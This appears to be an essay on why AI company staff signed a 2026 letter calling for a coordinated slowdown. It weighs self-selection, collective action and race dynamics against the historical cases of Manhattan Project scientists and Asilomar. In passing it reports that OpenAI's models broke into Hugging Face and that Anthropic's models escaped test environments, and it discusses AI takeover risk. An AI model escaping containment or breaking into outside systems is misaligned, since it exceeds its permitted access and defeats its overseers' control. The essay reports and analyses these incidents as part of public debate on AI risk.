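Many employees may have been worried before they joined. Hubinger, for example, worked at MIRI before he went to Anthropic. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have long presented their company as the more responsible one. If such a company attracts people who already think AI is dangerous, that would help explain why Anthropic had the highest share of signatures and Google, a large general company, had the lowest.

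Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI helps to separate this explanation from the possibility that staff signed because they knew more about the risks. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so if direct experience were the main cause of concern, its staff should have been the most likely to sign. The share who signed at Anthropic was about three times as high. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's models also escaped from test environments that summer, and the two companies announced their incidents about a week apart. Anthropic's staff may also have felt safer signing because their chief executive had signed. OpenAI's Sam Altman is not among the key signatories that Mowshowitz lists.

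Self-selection doesn't explain the timing, because Anthropic and OpenAI already employed many worried people in 2024, when only thirteen signed the right-to-warn letter. The companies have grown since then and the July letter was milder, but recent progress and the break-in probably account for much of the difference in signatures.

A company could measure both effects by surveying recruits on their first day and again after six months of working with its internal models. A rise in concern would suggest that knowledge gained on the job was the cause, while concern that began high and stayed level would be better explained by self-selection.

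### Why a small group can act

Worried people don't always organise. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to pursue a shared interest because each member benefits whether or not they contribute. Small groups do better, partly because one person's contribution makes a noticeable difference.

Everyone would benefit from a lower risk of extinction, so people are strongly tempted to leave the work to others. Suppose a researcher could lower the risk by 1 in 10 million by resigning publicly. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, the resignation is worth $8 billion to the world but only $1 to the researcher, so a researcher who cared only about their own survival would not give up a salary to do it.

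Olson's theory predicts that many employees will act when it requires little personal sacrifice, but few will when it requires a lot. Over 1,300 people signed a letter that two of the largest employers endorsed, while only a handful resigned. Those who resigned seem to have cared about more than their own share of the benefit.

Leading AI researchers have unusual power over their employers, because a company that ignores them may lose them to a rival. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that companies competing for the most sought-after researchers have offered them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

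Some employees may be willing to speak only if they know that others will too. A letter with many names shows them that others will, and both the military letter and the July letter had this purpose. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed in July partly because he thought the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate.

All of this explains how a worried group can act but not why it is worried, since a small group of well-paid researchers could just as easily organise against regulation.

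### A race that no company can leave alone

If every company would like to slow down but fears that its rivals won't, we would expect employees to ask for an agreement that binds every company. The July letter's request fits this prediction closely. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no one is willing to stop unilaterally, so "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

If five companies each create a 1 percent risk of an AI takeover, a company that stops alone gives up its business and removes only about a fifth of the total risk, or less if the other four hire its researchers and speed up. If all five stop together, they remove all of it.

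Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied to the letter, "They could just stop." He has a point, because the signatories include people who set the pace, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their models escaped. Executives could also promise publicly to slow down if named rivals did the same, and they would give up little if the rivals refused. Geoff Penington of OpenAI warns that a coordinated slowdown may conflict with competition law, which is a good reason to involve the government. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait while American companies slowed down. The letter calls for an international effort but doesn't explain how to persuade China to join it.

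Fear of rivals can also become an excuse for pushing ahead. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify doing so. Competition explains what employees asked for better than it explains who signed, because it affects all the companies, yet Anthropic's share of signatures was five times Google's.

### Whether the warnings are good for business

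Sceptics suspect that AI companies' warnings are marketing, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound very powerful. Others think big companies issue the warnings to get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If either group is right, we would expect the warnings to make the company look good or lead to such rules, and to come mainly from people who stand to profit.

Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and Axios reports that many people saw it as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. But companies rarely advertise a product by saying they have no plan for controlling it. Coxon gave up money by resigning two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI, even though he still has shares in OpenAI. Most employees with shares would profit from fast growth,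 which a slowdown would threaten.

Commercial interest explains the companies' behaviour better than it explains their staff's. Endorsing the letter required little of OpenAI and Anthropic, because it calls for government action and commits neither company to anything. It may also have improved their standing with lawmakers. But the letter doesn't propose a licensing requirement or test that a small company would fail, so it provides little support for the charge that it is meant to keep rivals out.

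Self-selection best predicts which companies' staff signed, and competition best predicts what they asked for. Neither explanation shows whether the staff are right about the danger, since someone who joined Anthropic because they feared AI may still have good reasons for that fear.

### Physicists in 1945 and biologists in 1975

Scientists have tried to restrain their own technology before. In June 1945, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, urged the American government to demonstrate the atomic bomb before using it on Japan. In July, the physicist Leo Szilard collected 70 signatures there on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Oppenheimer kept the petition from circulating at Los Alamos, and it never reached Truman.

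The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, so the 70 people who signed the petition were about 0.06 percent of the workforce. But in a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that month, only 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. Many who did not sign evidently had doubts too, and the same may be true of the 96 percent who did not sign in July 2026.

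The Chicago scientists had finished most of their part of the work by then, so they had little left to withhold. AI researchers have more power while companies still need them, but they could lose it as AI takes over more of the research, which is why Mowshowitz urges them to use it soon. The physicists had more success after the war, when they could speak openly. They lobbied for civilian control of atomic energy, and Congress established it in 1946.

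Biologists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, got further. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments in case they created a dangerous germ, and scientists largely complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous ones. The American government issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them later as the risks began to look smaller.

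Asilomar set a tolerable-risk goal without a number and showed that scientists can pause their own work. But pausing was easier then than it is for AI, because relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, many relied on the same public funders, and little money was yet at stake. The scientists who called for the pause also postponed their own experiments, whereas the signatories of the July letter have not promised to stop anything.

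Some people near the laboratories did not think scientists should make the decision alone. In 1976, when Harvard planned a new laboratory for this research, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings and halted the riskier experiments. It appointed a panel of residents, who questioned scientists on both sides for months. The residents let the work go ahead under slightly stricter rules than the government's.

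### Whether employees are the most organised group

Other groups have organised more people than AI company employees have. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence had over 50,000 signatories (AI Safety Newsletter), about 38 times as many as the July letter. Outside groups also have paid staff, and MIRI has a draft treaty. In November 2026, protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*).

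Employees were not the first to organise, since MIRI and PauseAI existed before the right-to-warn letter. Company leaders also made a joint public statement before most of their staff did. In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Ibrahim signed a declaration that the world should take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war.

Employees do much better by share, since 4 percent of the staff at three companies is a far larger share than 50,000 people out of eight billion. But a small group can easily reach a high share. Only about fifty living mathematicians have won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so three of them would be about 6 percent. Some medallists have written their own letter. Gowers says he did not sign it, but he joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, founded by Jacob Tsimerman, who won the medal in 2026 and then gave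 up mathematical research to work on AI safety.

AI company employees have the advantage of access. Unlike outside campaigners, they can examine unreleased models, argue with executives in person and refuse to do particular work.

The results of employee organising are harder to judge. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California, and employees say they helped bring this about. None of these gains sets a limit on risk. The company attributes its policies mainly to what it sees in its own technology. Executives were also responding to safety incidents and public hostility, so nobody can say how much staff pressure contributed.

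Insiders and outsiders also help one another. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the fears of "the very people building this technology" and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Coxon gave Sanders better evidence than most campaigners could, but could not have introduced a bill. Employees are the best-placed group, but not necessarily the most organised.

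### Whether closeness gives employees authority

AI researchers know more about the risks of AI than the public does, much as an engineer who finds a crack in a bridge knows more about the risk of collapse than the people who drive across it. The public should take researchers' warnings seriously, but researchers have no special right to decide how much risk other people should run.

Researchers would also be an unrepresentative group to make that choice. They earn high salaries from the technology, and many joined because they already held strong views about its dangers or benefits. They also disagree about the size of the risk, as Hubinger's and Irving's estimates show.

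Curi writes that any deal AI companies make with one another or with governments may also have to satisfy their top scientists. That would let these researchers block careful deals as well as reckless ones, though people who want more caution may welcome their influence at the moment. Hendrycks fears that some researchers would release dangerous AI even if the public had voted against it.

Employees have a better claim to act as witnesses. Voters and regulators can't inspect an unreleased model or hear the arguments inside a company, so they depend on staff to report what happens there, including when the company breaks its own rules. The thirteen signatories of the 2024 letter asked for protection to do that.
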